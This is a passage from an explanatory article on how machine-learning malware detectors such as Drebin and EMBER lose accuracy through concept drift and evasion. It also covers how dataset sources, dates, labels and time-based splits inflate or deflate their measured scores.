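# Concept drift and adaptive evasion in machine-learning malware classifiers

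## How a learned malware detector works and why it goes out of date

Malware is software written to harm a device's owner, for instance by stealing data or running up charges. A malware detector classifies a file as malware or goodware (harmless software). Traditional detectors compare files with signatures, which are patterns that analysts derive from malware they have already examined. A learned detector instead uses a statistical model. A training algorithm builds the model from many files already labelled as malware or goodware by finding combinations of traits that separate the two. Researchers have built such detectors for Windows programs since at least 2001. They are appealing because they can flag a file that no analyst has studied, as long as it resembles the malware in the training data.

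That resemblance weakens over months and years as software changes and malware changes with it, so a model trained on old files fits new ones less and less well. This is called concept drift. Malware authors also deliberately alter their files to get them past detectors, which is called evasion. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of a particular detector, or its outputs, to choose the next alteration.

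### From a file to a verdict

Every learned detector represents a file by its features, which are measurable traits recorded as a list of numbers (a vector). Training produces a model that converts this vector into a score, and the detector compares the score with a threshold to label the file malicious or benign.

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) described an Android detector that later studies still use as a reference. It collects eight sets of features. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares the hardware and permissions it needs, its named components, and the system events it responds to. The other four come from the app's code: two groups of sensitive API calls (requests to functions of the operating system), the permissions the code actually uses, and network addresses. In the original data, these sets held about 545,000 distinct features. Each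 feature has its own place in the vector, set to 1 if the app has the feature and 0 if it does not.

Drebin's model is a linear support vector machine. Training looks for the flat boundary that separates malware from goodware with the widest margin, and the result is one weight *w* for each feature *s*. The score of an app *x* is then a plain sum:

f(x) = Σ w_s, taken over the features s present in x

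The detector flags an app if its score f(x) exceeds a threshold t. An analyst can trace a verdict to the app's traits by checking how much each one added to the score. For example, FakeInstaller is a malware family, a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour. Its members hid in copies of popular apps and sent expensive text messages. On average, the call that sends a message added 1.12 to their score, the matching permission added 0.84 and the declared telephone hardware added 0.57.

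The second example works on Windows programs. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released features and labels for 1.1 million files, together with the code that computes the features. They withheld the files, partly because copyright law often prevents sharing benign software. In the version they described, each file is represented by a vector of 2,351 numbers. Some summarise the file's parsed structure, such as its header, sections and imported functions. Others, such as counts of each byte value, need no parsing. There are too many function names to give each its own place in the vector, so a hashing procedure assigns them to a fixed number of slots, and unrelated names sometimes share one.

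Anderson and Roth trained a boosted-tree model on these vectors. A decision tree sends a file through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the combined leaf values give the score. The EMBER model had 100 trees with 31 leaves each. At a threshold of 0.871, it caught just under 93% of the malware in the test set and flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless files. At a looser threshold that flagged up to 1% of harmless files, it caught more than 98% of the malware. Anderson and Roth called their dataset relatively easy because they kept only malware that more than 40 antivirus products had recognised.

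The current version of the benchmark, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It extends the vector to 2,568 numbers, adding features for things such as digital signatures and parsing errors, and counts a file as malware if five or more unrelated antivirus products flagged it. An untuned boosted-tree model caught 94.48% of this malware while flagging 1% of goodware. The lower figure doesn't show that the method got worse, because the two results come from different files, labels and features.

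Both detectors use static features, which software can read from a file without running it. Dynamic detection runs the program and records what it does, such as its sequence of calls to the operating system. Static detection can stop a malicious file before it executes, and it takes little computation. Drebin needed about ten seconds on the phones of its day. However, static detection misses code that an app decrypts or loads only while running. Drebin can detect the calls that load such code, but it cannot analyse the code itself.

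Detectors that use run-time features also go out of date. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) compared 166 static features with 288 system-call counts in Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Accuracy fell for both kinds of feature as the gap between training and test years widened, and neither kind was consistently better.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector with Drebin's published rates, 94% of malware caught and 1% of goodware flagged, examines 10,000 Android apps, of which 1,000 are malware. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) settled on this 10% share in *TESSERACT* after finding estimates from 6% to about 16%.

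| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Goodware | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malware caught, here 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. The false-positive rate is the share of goodware wrongly flagged, 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 940 out of 1,030, or about 91%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.93 here.

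Precision depends on how common malware is, so a change in the mix of files can be mistaken for a change in the detector. If only 100 of the 10,000 apps were malicious, the same detector would catch 94 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Its precision would drop to 49%, although its recall and false-positive rate would be unchanged.

### Concept drift in symbols

Let x be the feature vector of a file and y its true class. The files a detector scans in a given period follow some joint distribution P(x, y), which equals P(y|x) × P(x). P(x) describes how common each combination of features is, and P(y|x) gives the chance that a file with those features is malware. Training estimates P(y|x), at least implicitly, from past files. The estimate stays good only if later files come from the same joint distribution, and under drift they do not.

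In virtual drift, also called covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of API calls that become more or less frequent over time. A malware author who replaces an outdated call with its modern equivalent causes this kind of drift if the new combination of features was always a sign of malware but used to be rare. The correct verdict for each vector does not change, but more files now fall in regions where the model had few training examples.

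In real drift, P(y|x) changes. Barbero and colleagues describe a new malware family whose features are indistinguishable from those of goodware. For example, 10 of 1,000 apps with the same feature vector might be malicious at first, and 400 of 1,000 in a later batch. The chance of malware given x has then risen from 1% to 40%, and a model that passes every app with that vector misses 400 malicious apps instead of 10. No threshold can separate these malicious apps from the benign ones, because their features are identical.

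Both factors can also change together. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan and colleagues studied the Android family Dnotua, which was absent from the first months of a 2014–2018 dataset and became common in the fourth year. About 88% of its samples contain a call that starts a background service, and a similar share contain the address of a legitimate Google tracking tool. Among goodware, 39% have the address but only 6% have the call. When Dnotua spread, apps with both traits became more common, and a larger share of them were malicious.

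A change in malware's overall share, P(y), belongs here too. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x), so if P(x|y) stays the same for both classes, a rise in malware's share makes malware more likely at every x where both classes occur. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it is very hard to work out how much of a detector's error each type of change causes, so security researchers tend to call all of them concept drift.

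### Where the change comes from

New malware families are the most obvious reason a detector goes out of date. Arp and colleagues removed one family at a time from Drebin's training data and found that the detector then had difficulty recognising it. Putting back ten samples raised average detection by more than 25 percent, because the members of a family are often the same app with small modifications. Joyce and colleagues ran a similar test with 75 families that appear in the last 12 weeks of their data but never in the training year. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.997 on the full test set and 0.899 on the new families. Some of the gap arises because malware made up half of the first set and less than 1% of the second, and precision falls when malware is rare. They still concluded that the model copes with new versions of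 known families and does worse on new families.

Old families change at very different speeds. In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) distinguish three processes of change. In natural evolution, programmers fix bugs and add functions. In environmental evolution, changes to compilers and libraries alter the finished file even if the malicious code stays the same. In polymorphic evolution, tools called packers compress or encrypt a program afresh, so that each copy looks different on disk. Singh and colleagues unpacked more than 3,500 samples of three Windows families, spanning over five years, and found negligible drift in their short instruction sequences. They warn against extending this result to malware in general, but most of the change in those three families seems to have come from packing.

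Chow and colleagues looked for the causes of the decline. They trained a linear model with Drebin features on the first six months of their dataset and then, for each later month, trained a second model that also had half of that month's files. Where the second model did much better than the first on the other half, they used the files it newly caught to identify what had changed. Most of the loss came from two families: Dnotua, which was new, and Airpush, which was already in the training data but whose features changed. A model trained on goodware and early Airpush samples caught only 51% of the later ones. The same test on another family, Revmob, caught 100%, apparently because its samples kept contacting the same addresses. The analysis covers only the five largest of 177 families, and smaller ones may behave differently.

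Platforms and goodware also change. Operating-system updates add new functions and retire old ones, and developers of harmless apps adopt new advertising and tracking services. These changes could raise false alarms or make malware harder to distinguish from goodware, but they did little of either in Chow and colleagues' data. Giving the model each month's new goodware as well as its new malware barely improved the results.

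Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested Android and Windows detectors in *Is It Overkill?* and found that shifts in the distribution of existing features caused most of the decline in performance. New features, such as functions and addresses absent from the training data, had little or no effect. Dnotua fits this finding. The original model already had a weight for the Google address, but it was only 0.7, compared with 42 in the model trained on the family.

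Some apparent drift may come from how researchers collect files. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, found striking differences in detector performance between two Android datasets covering the same period. If drift came only from real-world changes, detectors should perform similarly on two representative samples.

### Drift that nobody aimed, and evasion that somebody did

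Drift and evasion are easy to tell apart in a laboratory, because the experimenter makes the evasive changes. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* treats platform updates, ordinary app development and the turnover of malware families as natural drift, separate from changes computed to defeat a model. Files collected in the field contain no record of why their developers changed them. When Airpush's features shifted, its developers may have been evading a scanner or updating their product.

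Whether a change in malware counts as evasion or drift can also depend on which detector its author meant to defeat. A malware author who packs a program to defeat signature scanners also changes its byte statistics, which disturbs an EMBER-style model that the author may never have heard of. The change is evasion for the scanner but closer to drift for the learned model. Barbero and colleagues attribute much of the change in malware to profit, since malware authors earn more when stores, antivirus companies and users fail to notice them. On this view, much of the drift that researchers record is a by-product of attempts to evade these groups.

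For the EMBER2024 dataset, Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five flagged in a scan a month or more later. They call these files evasive. Their model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57 on these files, compared with 0.90 on new families, even though malware was rarer in the new-family test. The evasive files were hard to detect, but the scans cannot show whether their authors had tested them against antivirus products or had simply written something unusual.

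*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that used an evasion tool to simulate drift, because the tool provides a known starting point for the change, which field data lack. However, the simulated drift includes only the kinds of change the tool can make, and no new families or platform updates.

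Malware authors may respond when a company retrains its detector, unlike other sources of drift such as a new version of Android. Barbero and colleagues note that attackers can switch behaviour suddenly when defences improve. A test score measures how a detector performs on files whose authors mostly had not yet faced it, and deploying the detector gives malware authors a reason to change their methods. The same is true of spam filters and any other learned defence whose opponents can observe what gets through. For this reason, Arp and colleagues recommended frequent retraining on representative data, which they expected to limit such attacks but not rule them out.

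## Choosing the files, dates and labels for a test

The choice of test files can affect a detector's score more than the choice of model. Chow and colleagues showed this in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, where they ran five Android detectors on two datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years. Both datasets had appeared in leading security papers and satisfied the field's usual rules for tests over time, yet all five detectors scored higher on APIGraph. The table includes results for Drebin and for HCC, a neural network that learns to group malware by family. Each model was trained on one year and tested on the next, and the F1 figures are averages over four such pairs of years.

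| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Apps from 2014–2018 | 241,611 | 259,230 |
| Date assigned to an app | First submission to VirusTotal | Last change to the app's code file |
| Engines needed for a malware label | 15 | 4 |
| Main source of goodware | Google Play | Google Play |
| Main source of malware | VirusShare, a malware archive (82%) | Google Play (49%) and Anzhi, a Chinese store (38%) |
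| Average F1, Drebin | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Average F1, HCC | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The malware also changed differently in the two datasets. In Transcendent, new families steadily replaced those present in 2014, while APIGraph had no clear trend. Chow and colleagues proposed five causes for the gap: the app markets, the type of date, the VirusTotal threshold (how many antivirus engines must flag a file), the size of the dataset and luck in the choice of training year. The choice of training year alone can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On Transcendent, Drebin scored 0.79 and a neural network with the same features scored 0.52 when both were trained on 2016 data and tested on 2017 data. One year later, Drebin scored 0.64 and the neural network 0.82.

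*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2026) revised this study and added a survey of 527 papers that found 42 Android malware datasets. More than a dozen of these reuse malware from Drebin or the older MalGenome collection, all of it from 2010–2012. The survey gives no collection period for about ten of the datasets, and several datasets contain roughly equal amounts of malware and goodware.

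### Where the files come from

Most Android researchers now start with AndroZoo, an archive of more than 25 million apps from Google Play and other stores that submits each app to VirusTotal. VirusShare is another popular source, but it holds only malware, so testers must find goodware elsewhere. The detector can then score well by learning which source an app came from.

To measure this effect, Chow and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 apps, half of them malware, and test sets of 5,000 with 10% malware. They varied only the markets and averaged five runs, without separating the files by time. These are some of the F1 scores:

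| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Reverse arrangement | 0.082 | 0.076 |

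The worst design produced the highest scores in the table. When the experimenters swapped the origins of malware and goodware, the same models did worse than a rule that flags every app, which would score 0.18 on a test set with 10% malware. Even a detector trained properly on one group of markets transfers badly to another, which is a separate problem shown in the middle rows. Training on an even mix of markets helped. Drebin then scored 0.740 on Google Play and 0.659 on the other markets, close to its results with matched training.

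Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, found the same shortcut in a much larger comparison of six detectors. They took both malware and goodware from Google Play in one set of tests, and paired VirusShare malware with AndroZoo goodware in another. Almost all the detectors scored higher with the mixed sources. File size partly indicated the label in those tests, because the VirusShare malware averaged 7.3 MB and the goodware paired with it averaged 17.5 MB. Ranking apps by size alone achieved an average precision of 72.3% on the mixed sets and 51.6% on the Google Play sets, where chance is about 50%.

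Mixed sources also hid drift. Between the first and second test years, average recall fell by 12.9 percentage points on the Google Play sets but only 2.2 on the mixed sets. A tester with mismatched sources could conclude that a detector resists drift when it has only learned to distinguish the archives, whose differences change little over time.

Taking all the apps from one store does not remove every shortcut. Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately naive classifier that uses only the names of an app's code packages, which do not describe what the code does. Its F1 averaged about 5% below Drebin's, and in one test period it beat all six detectors.

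Chow and colleagues recommend taking malware and goodware from the same market. Researchers who want to cover several markets should sample each separately and report the best and worst single-market results. Using Google Play alone reduces coverage. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, warns that sampling can miss malware spread through regional stores, direct installation or targeted campaigns. AndroZoo has few apps from Chinese markets, where malware tends to be more common.

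Some files also drop out during processing. For *LAMDA*, a dataset of just over a million Android apps, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) requested 20% more files than they needed because some would not download or decompile. *McNdroid* (2026) began with about 1.5 million apps and kept the 858,859 that had every type of feature available. Such losses may not be random. Haque and colleagues cite SoumniBot, a trojan that garbles its manifest to obstruct analysis, and a pipeline that discards unreadable apps could discard this kind of malware more often than other apps.

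### Which date to trust

An Android app can have several dates. Its code file has a last-modified date, VirusTotal records when it first received the app, Google Play records when the developer uploaded it, and AndroZoo records when its crawler collected it. The code file's date is easy to obtain, but it can be wrong, and it shows when the app was built, not when it was released.

To test whether this matters, Chow and colleagues tried to rebuild the malware part of the Transcendent dataset. In 2025 they drew five new samples from AndroZoo, each of 26,387 malicious apps, using the original threshold, years and monthly counts, and dating each app by the date inside its file. The mix of families differed greatly from the original. AndroZoo had added many malicious apps with old internal dates since the first sampling. When Chow and colleagues excluded these later additions, the family mix moved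 much closer to Transcendent's. The malware that researchers find for 2016 using internal dates therefore depends on when they take their sample.

The choice of dates also changes how quickly detectors appear to decline. Chow and colleagues trained all five detectors on Transcendent's 2016 apps and tested them on apps from 2017 and 2018. Performance stayed stable with internal dates, but every detector's performance fell more through 2017 and the first half of 2018 with crawl dates. A likely reason is that internal dates place some late-arriving malware in the training year, so the detectors are trained on threats that had not yet appeared.

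Late crawling could explain some of the additional decline. The median gap between publication and crawling was only five days for Google Play apps, but about half of Transcendent's malware came from elsewhere, where the crawler may have been slower. Crawl dates don't help for 2015, because AndroZoo added none of Transcendent's apps that year.

Chow and colleagues recommend using the crawl date as a substitute for the store's upload date, their first choice, which AndroZoo has provided for Google Play apps collected since June 2020. They advise against using VirusTotal's first-submission date for Android. When they took two datasets with different types of date and sorted each by the type used in the other, most apps barely changed position, so they treat the first-submission date as another approximation of the build date.

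A tester can catch some false dates by examining the code. *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) looks up when Android introduced each function that an app calls. An app cannot be older than the newest function it calls, so an app dated 2021 that calls a function from 2023 must have the wrong date. The check cannot catch a recorded date that is too late.

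Windows testers have fewer ways to date files, because no archive crawls Windows software the way AndroZoo crawls app stores. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues dated files by their first submission to VirusTotal and collected each day's new files as they arrived. Chow and colleagues accept the first sighting as the best available estimate for Windows. That date can still be late, because malware may circulate before anyone uploads a copy.

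### How many engines must flag a file

Researchers usually label a file as malware when the number of VirusTotal's roughly 70 engines that flag it is above some threshold, and rarely examine files by hand. *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 115 papers that relied on VirusTotal, noted that the engines often disagree. *An Analysis of Android Malware* found that in a collection of 2.47 million malicious Android apps, the share flagged by any two engines never exceeded 52%.

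A low detection threshold labels more benign files as malware, while a high one leaves only malware that most antivirus engines already recognise. In AndroZoo, according to Chow and colleagues, a threshold of 4 captures 44% of all malware and a threshold of 15 only 14%. Contrary to their expectation, the stricter threshold had little direct effect on the mix of malware families. It did change the mix of markets, because a higher threshold selects more malware from a few sources such as VirusShare, and so it can bring back the market shortcut. For this reason they first recommended a threshold of 4, then lowered it to 2 in *Beyond the TESSERACT*.

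Some antivirus companies license another's engine, own one another or share data, so five detections may reflect only one independent judgment. Joyce and colleagues required five detections and counted only products without such known ties.

Researchers can check thresholds against hand-labelled apps. *Maat* (2020) reports that thresholds of 3 or 4 labelled a set of 2019 apps more accurately than a threshold of 1 or a requirement that half the engines agree. But accuracy fluctuated between July and November 2019, and *Maat* concludes that no fixed threshold stays reliable for long. The evidence for this conclusion is limited because the 2019 set contained only ten malicious apps, according to *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), so one app crossing a threshold shifts recall by ten percentage points. For thresholds from 3 to 6, accuracy on the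 benign apps did not change between the two dates compared.

*AndroTruth* (2025) takes its labels from technical reports in which experts analysed the malware, rather than from the number of antivirus engines that flag a file. These labels rest on firmer evidence, but the reports cover only what analysts chose to publish. Banking trojans and spyware make up nearly 70% of the collection, which may reflect analysts' interests as well as the malware in circulation.

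Files with only a few detections remain a problem at any threshold above 1. These files, known as greyware, are a mix of false alarms, aggressive advertising apps and new malware that most engines don't yet recognise. Researchers usually drop them. Haque and colleagues labelled apps with no detections as goodware and those with at least 4 as malware, and discarded the rest. Tegegn and Rubin did the same with a threshold of 5.

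Dropping greyware, the files on which antivirus products disagree, makes the labels cleaner and the test easier. A deployed detector still has to classify these files, and its score on the clear cases is weak evidence of how well it does so. Chow and colleagues call greyware an open problem. Lowering the threshold for a malware label to two detections leaves only files with a single detection in dispute, but makes the malware labels less certain. A tester could keep the disputed files as a separate set and report how many the detector flags, without labeling each one as malicious or benign.

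### How long to wait for the labels

Antivirus companies revise their verdicts as they learn more. A new malicious file may have no detections on its first day and dozens a few months later. A tester who labels it on the first day will record it as goodware, and will then count a false alarm if a detector correctly flags it.

Joyce and colleagues retrieved a VirusTotal report within 24 hours of each file's first submission and another at least 90 days after that submission. VirusTotal does not rescan files on its own, so a later report can contain an old verdict. They therefore made sure every apparently benign file was rescanned at least 30 days after submission, requesting the scan themselves if necessary. Same-day labels would have counted all their evasive files as goodware, because no product flagged those files at first.

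A month may still be too short. Papers by Tegegn and Rubin and by Chow and colleagues cite earlier research, including Zhu and colleagues' study, showing that labels become much more stable after about a year. Tegegn and Rubin used apps that were at least two years old and fetched their latest VirusTotal results in January 2025. They did not rely on AndroZoo's counts, because these come from the scan made when an app entered the archive. LAMDA and *McNdroid* use those counts. LAMDA's apps run into 2025, and its newest labels are the least settled, which could look like a drop in the detector's performance.

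The drawbacks of waiting for labels are that a test with year-old labels doesn't measure how well a classifier detects this year's malware, and that new scans take time. Chow and colleagues report a limit of 500 VirusTotal queries per user per day. At that rate, one user would need about ten months to check the 151,312 apps in Tegegn and Rubin's study.

Settled labels are right for scoring a detector, but training on them can inflate its measured performance. A detector built in June 2023 could have learned only from the verdicts available then, including the mistaken ones. Training it on labels from 2025 gives it two years of corrections that no real detector would have had at the time.

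### Removing near-duplicates

Malware authors often release many slightly altered copies of one program. If some copies are in the training data and others are in the test data, a detector can score well by memorising. A widely copied program can also distort the test because it may be counted hundreds of times.

The simplest way to find duplicate files is to compare their cryptographic hashes, which match only if the files are identical. Changing one byte defeats this method. Tegegn and Rubin also kept only the latest app for each package name, the identifier that an Android developer gives an app. This removes earlier versions of an app but not the same malicious code published under other names. It also discards much of the data. In 2025, AndroZoo had fewer than 100 malicious Google Play apps left for each year from 2024 onwards.

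Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies using TLSH, a fingerprint that is similar for similar files. They discarded a file if its TLSH distance from one already chosen was 30 or less, a cutoff that wrongly matches unrelated files about 0.002% of the time. They compared only files from the same week, so near-copies from different weeks can appear in both the training and test data. This may be acceptable, because real detectors also have to classify new copies of old malware, but the overall score then combines recognition of familiar programs with detection of unfamiliar ones.

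Duplicates can change which type of model looks best. *R+R* (2024) re-examined Android detectors that use static features and found that well-tuned tree-based models consistently beat more complex neural networks, especially after duplicates were removed. A tester who suspects that memorisation is affecting the results can score the detector with and without near-copies. A large gap between the scores would confirm the suspicion.

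### How much malware to include

Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps in each year of LAMDA. They deliberately departed from the share of about 10% malware that Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) had assumed in the original *TESSERACT* paper. They argued that a model trained mostly on goodware may learn a skewed picture of malware, whereas a balanced set exposes it to more families, including rare ones, and to more evasive techniques. With 100,000 apps a year, a 10% share would leave only 10,000 malicious apps, and many small families would be missing. LAMDA has 1,380 families, plus about 150,000 malicious apps with no family label.

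The case for a realistic share concerns the score. If π is the share of malware, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* rebuilt 18 older detection methods and reported accuracies above 98% on a balanced set of 124,000 apps. If such a detector misses 2% of malware and flags 2% of goodware, its precision is 98% when half the apps are malicious but 84% when a tenth are. When Tegegn and Rubin tested the same trained models with malware cut from half to a tenth of the test set, F1 fell by 19.7% on average, although recall stayed the same. On the Google Play sets, the drop in F1 ranged from 11.5% for MamaDroid, which uses sequences of function calls, to 26% for RevealDroid, which counts function calls.

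Considering training and test data separately resolves much of the dispute. A balanced training set can preserve rare families while the test set keeps a realistic share of malware, as in the market experiment by Chow and colleagues. A tester can also keep all the malware in the test set, measure recall and the false-positive rate, and use them to calculate precision for any share of malware. But F1 from a balanced test is not a valid forecast of performance in real use.

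LAMDA has a shortage of malware samples for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025, and malware makes up about 37% of the dataset overall. Precision falls as malware becomes rarer, so part of any decline in F1 across LAMDA could come from the changing share of malware, which makes recall the safer measure of drift.

The 10% figure is uncertain. Chow and colleagues note that it averages several sources from 2019 and may be out of date, and that malware's share of AndroZoo varied from month to month in 2014–2018. They keep the figure for consistency between datasets and because better numbers would require help from several companies.

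### How many files, and the construction of Hypercube

The remaining decision is how many apps to collect. Chow and colleagues used the standard formula for survey sample size, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. Applying the formula once to all AndroZoo apps from 2014–2018 gives a sample of only 7,340 apps, or about 12 malicious ones a month. Applying it to each month separately, with malware held at 10%, gives 389,920 apps, or about 650 malicious ones a month. APIGraph and Transcendent averaged 373 and 439 malicious apps a month, so both were too small by this standard. Even with 650, the same formula gives an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way for a monthly recall near 50%.

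The Hypercube dataset combines these choices. Chow and colleagues took apps from 2021 to 2023, so that the labels had time to settle, and only from Google Play, so that malware and goodware shared a source. They dated each app by its upload to the store, set the VirusTotal threshold at 2 and used the monthly formula with 10% malware. The result has 196,450 apps. They drew three samples this way and released the first as file hashes and features. An earlier build, with a threshold of 4, had 159,839 apps, and four of the five detectors scored lower on it than on Transcendent. Because every app comes from Google Play, Hypercube cannot be used to measure how a detector would perform on apps from other stores. Chow and colleagues' market experiment suggests that results there would be much worse.

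## Splitting the data by time and scoring the decline

A tester with a dated and labelled collection must still choose which files to use for training and which for testing. Malware researchers have often used k-fold cross-validation. With k = 10, the tester shuffles the files into ten equal groups, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth. The tester repeats this until each group has been the test set once, then averages the ten scores. The average is a sound estimate of performance when past and future files come from the same distribution, but it is too high under concept drift, when the distribution changes over time.

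### Why a random split flatters a detector

The main reason is that relatives of almost every test file end up in the training set. Suppose a malware family has only three members. When one is in the test group, each of the other two has about a 90% chance to be in the training groups, so both are missing from training only about 1% of the time. In a family of twenty, the chance that all the relatives are missing is practically zero. The model therefore mostly has to recognise variants of malware it has already learned, whereas a deployed detector also has to classify files from families that appeared after its training data ended.

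A random split also trains the model on data that would not have been available when some of the test apps appeared. A model tested on apps from 2015 may have been trained on apps built in 2018, which contain functions, advertising services and network addresses that became common only after 2015.

Repeated random splits have the same weakness. According to Kan and colleagues, the original Drebin results came from ten such splits, each with about two thirds of the files for training and one third for testing. Cross-validation can still estimate how a detector would perform if nothing changed, but Pendlebury and colleagues point out that this estimate needs malware and goodware from the same period and a realistic share of malware.

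### The three rules of TESSERACT

TESSERACT replaces the random split with three rules. Let Tr be the training set, Ts the test set and time(s) the date of file s. The tester divides the test period into slots of equal length Δ, usually one month, each with enough files for a meaningful score.

1. Training strictly precedes testing: time(s_i) < time(s_j) for every s_i in Tr and every s_j in Ts.
2. Malware and goodware in each test slot share the same dates: t_min ≤ time(s_k) ≤ t_max for every file s_k in the slot, where t_min and t_max are the earliest and latest dates in it.
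3. The test's malware share matches the field: δ ≈ σ̂, where δ is the average share of malware in the test set and σ̂ is the estimated share among the files that a deployed detector would scan.

Earlier researchers had proposed the rule that training data must predate test data, and Pendlebury and colleagues added the other two. The ordering rule has to cover every choice that shapes the model, because choosing features or thresholds using the whole collection leaks information from the test period, even if the model never trains on a test file. For example, Kan and colleagues reduced Drebin's roughly two million features to 10,000 by keeping those with the largest weights in a model trained only on 2014 apps. They then tested on later years. When they tuned a model, they used the last four months of the training year.

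Read literally, the formula for shared dates holds for any set of files, because its limits come from those same files. The intended requirement is that the malware and goodware within a slot come from the same period. The same should hold for the training set, or the model may learn differences between periods, such as which versions of Android's functions an app calls.

Under the rule on malware's share, the tester can still choose any share for training. A higher share moves the decision boundary towards the goodware, so the model catches more malware but also raises more false alarms.

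Researchers still use these rules. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) followed them in *DRMD* to test a detector trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts and penalises wrong ones. But following the rules does not make two tests comparable, as the gap between APIGraph and Transcendent showed.

### How much the split changes the score

Kan and colleagues measured the bias with 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table gives F1 scores for malware, and every training and test set contained 10% malware.

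| How the apps were split | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and goodware from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Realistic: train on 2014, test on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

In cross-validation, the training groups contain apps from all five years, so the model trains on examples from nearly every family and period in the test data.

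The next row separates the training and test periods but includes past apps in the test. Recognising old malware has some value because old malware keeps circulating, as Chow and colleagues confirmed with companies in the industry. It is also easier than detecting future malware, since a model that has learned one variant of an old family will probably recognise others. The score averages the two tasks, so it falls between those of cross-validation and the realistic split.

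In the row with mismatched periods, the test malware is correctly newer than the training malware, but the malware and goodware come from different years. The model can then learn to tell old apps from new ones. In their original experiment on 129,728 apps, Pendlebury and colleagues found that this mistake raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 in the realistic split to 0.77. In the extended experiment, it lowered Drebin's score and hardly changed DeepDrebin's. A likely reason is that relying on an app's age improves the score only if malware and goodware differ in age the same way in the test as in training, and otherwise lowers it, as with the swapped app markets in the previous section. A score from mismatched dates could therefore be too high or too low.

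Drebin scores 0.47 on the realistic split, a little over half its cross-validation score. Some of this loss may come from having less training data rather than from drift. The 2014 training set has about 58,000 apps, while cross-validation trained each model on roughly 233,000. The table is weak evidence that DeepDrebin ages worse than Drebin, because the two perform almost equally over the four years in the same study's monthly scores.

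When the evaluation also broke the rule on malware's share, with 90% malware in training and testing, both detectors scored 0.98 in cross-validation. Drebin's reported score can therefore be 0.47 or 0.98 with the same collection of apps and the same learning algorithm.

Bias can also change which detector looks best. MamaDroid's published F1 was as high as 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malware. By published figures, it would have ranked above the other two detectors in the original TESSERACT study, Drebin and a neural network. When Pendlebury and colleagues applied all three rules, it came last, with an F1 of 0.32 against Drebin's 0.58.

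### Why the share of malware changes F1

Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of goodware, and a tester runs it on 10,000 files. Its F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of malware files caught, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of malware files missed.

| Malware in the test | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
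| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 99% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 90 | 90% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% | 0.57 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Reducing malware from half of the files to a tenth lowers F1 by only 0.04 before rounding, because false alarms are still few compared with detections. At 1% malware, false alarms outnumber detections and F1 falls sharply.

F1 falls more steeply for a detector with more false positives. If this one flagged 5% of goodware, its F1 would fall from 0.86 when half the samples are malware to 0.71 when a tenth are. That is closer to the average drop of about a fifth in Tegegn and Rubin's tests.

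The share of malware should also stay fairly constant from month to month. Kan and colleagues allowed it to vary between 8% and 12%. Variation in that range would change F1 by less than 0.02 for the detector in the table.

### Area Under Time

A test over several years produces a curve of monthly scores, and two such curves are hard to compare. TESSERACT summarises each curve with Area Under Time (AUT). The tester first computes the chosen measure for each month using only that month's files. Kan and colleagues prefer this to a cumulative score over all the test files so far, because that would smooth out recent changes.

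If f(x_k) is the score in month k and there are N months, then:

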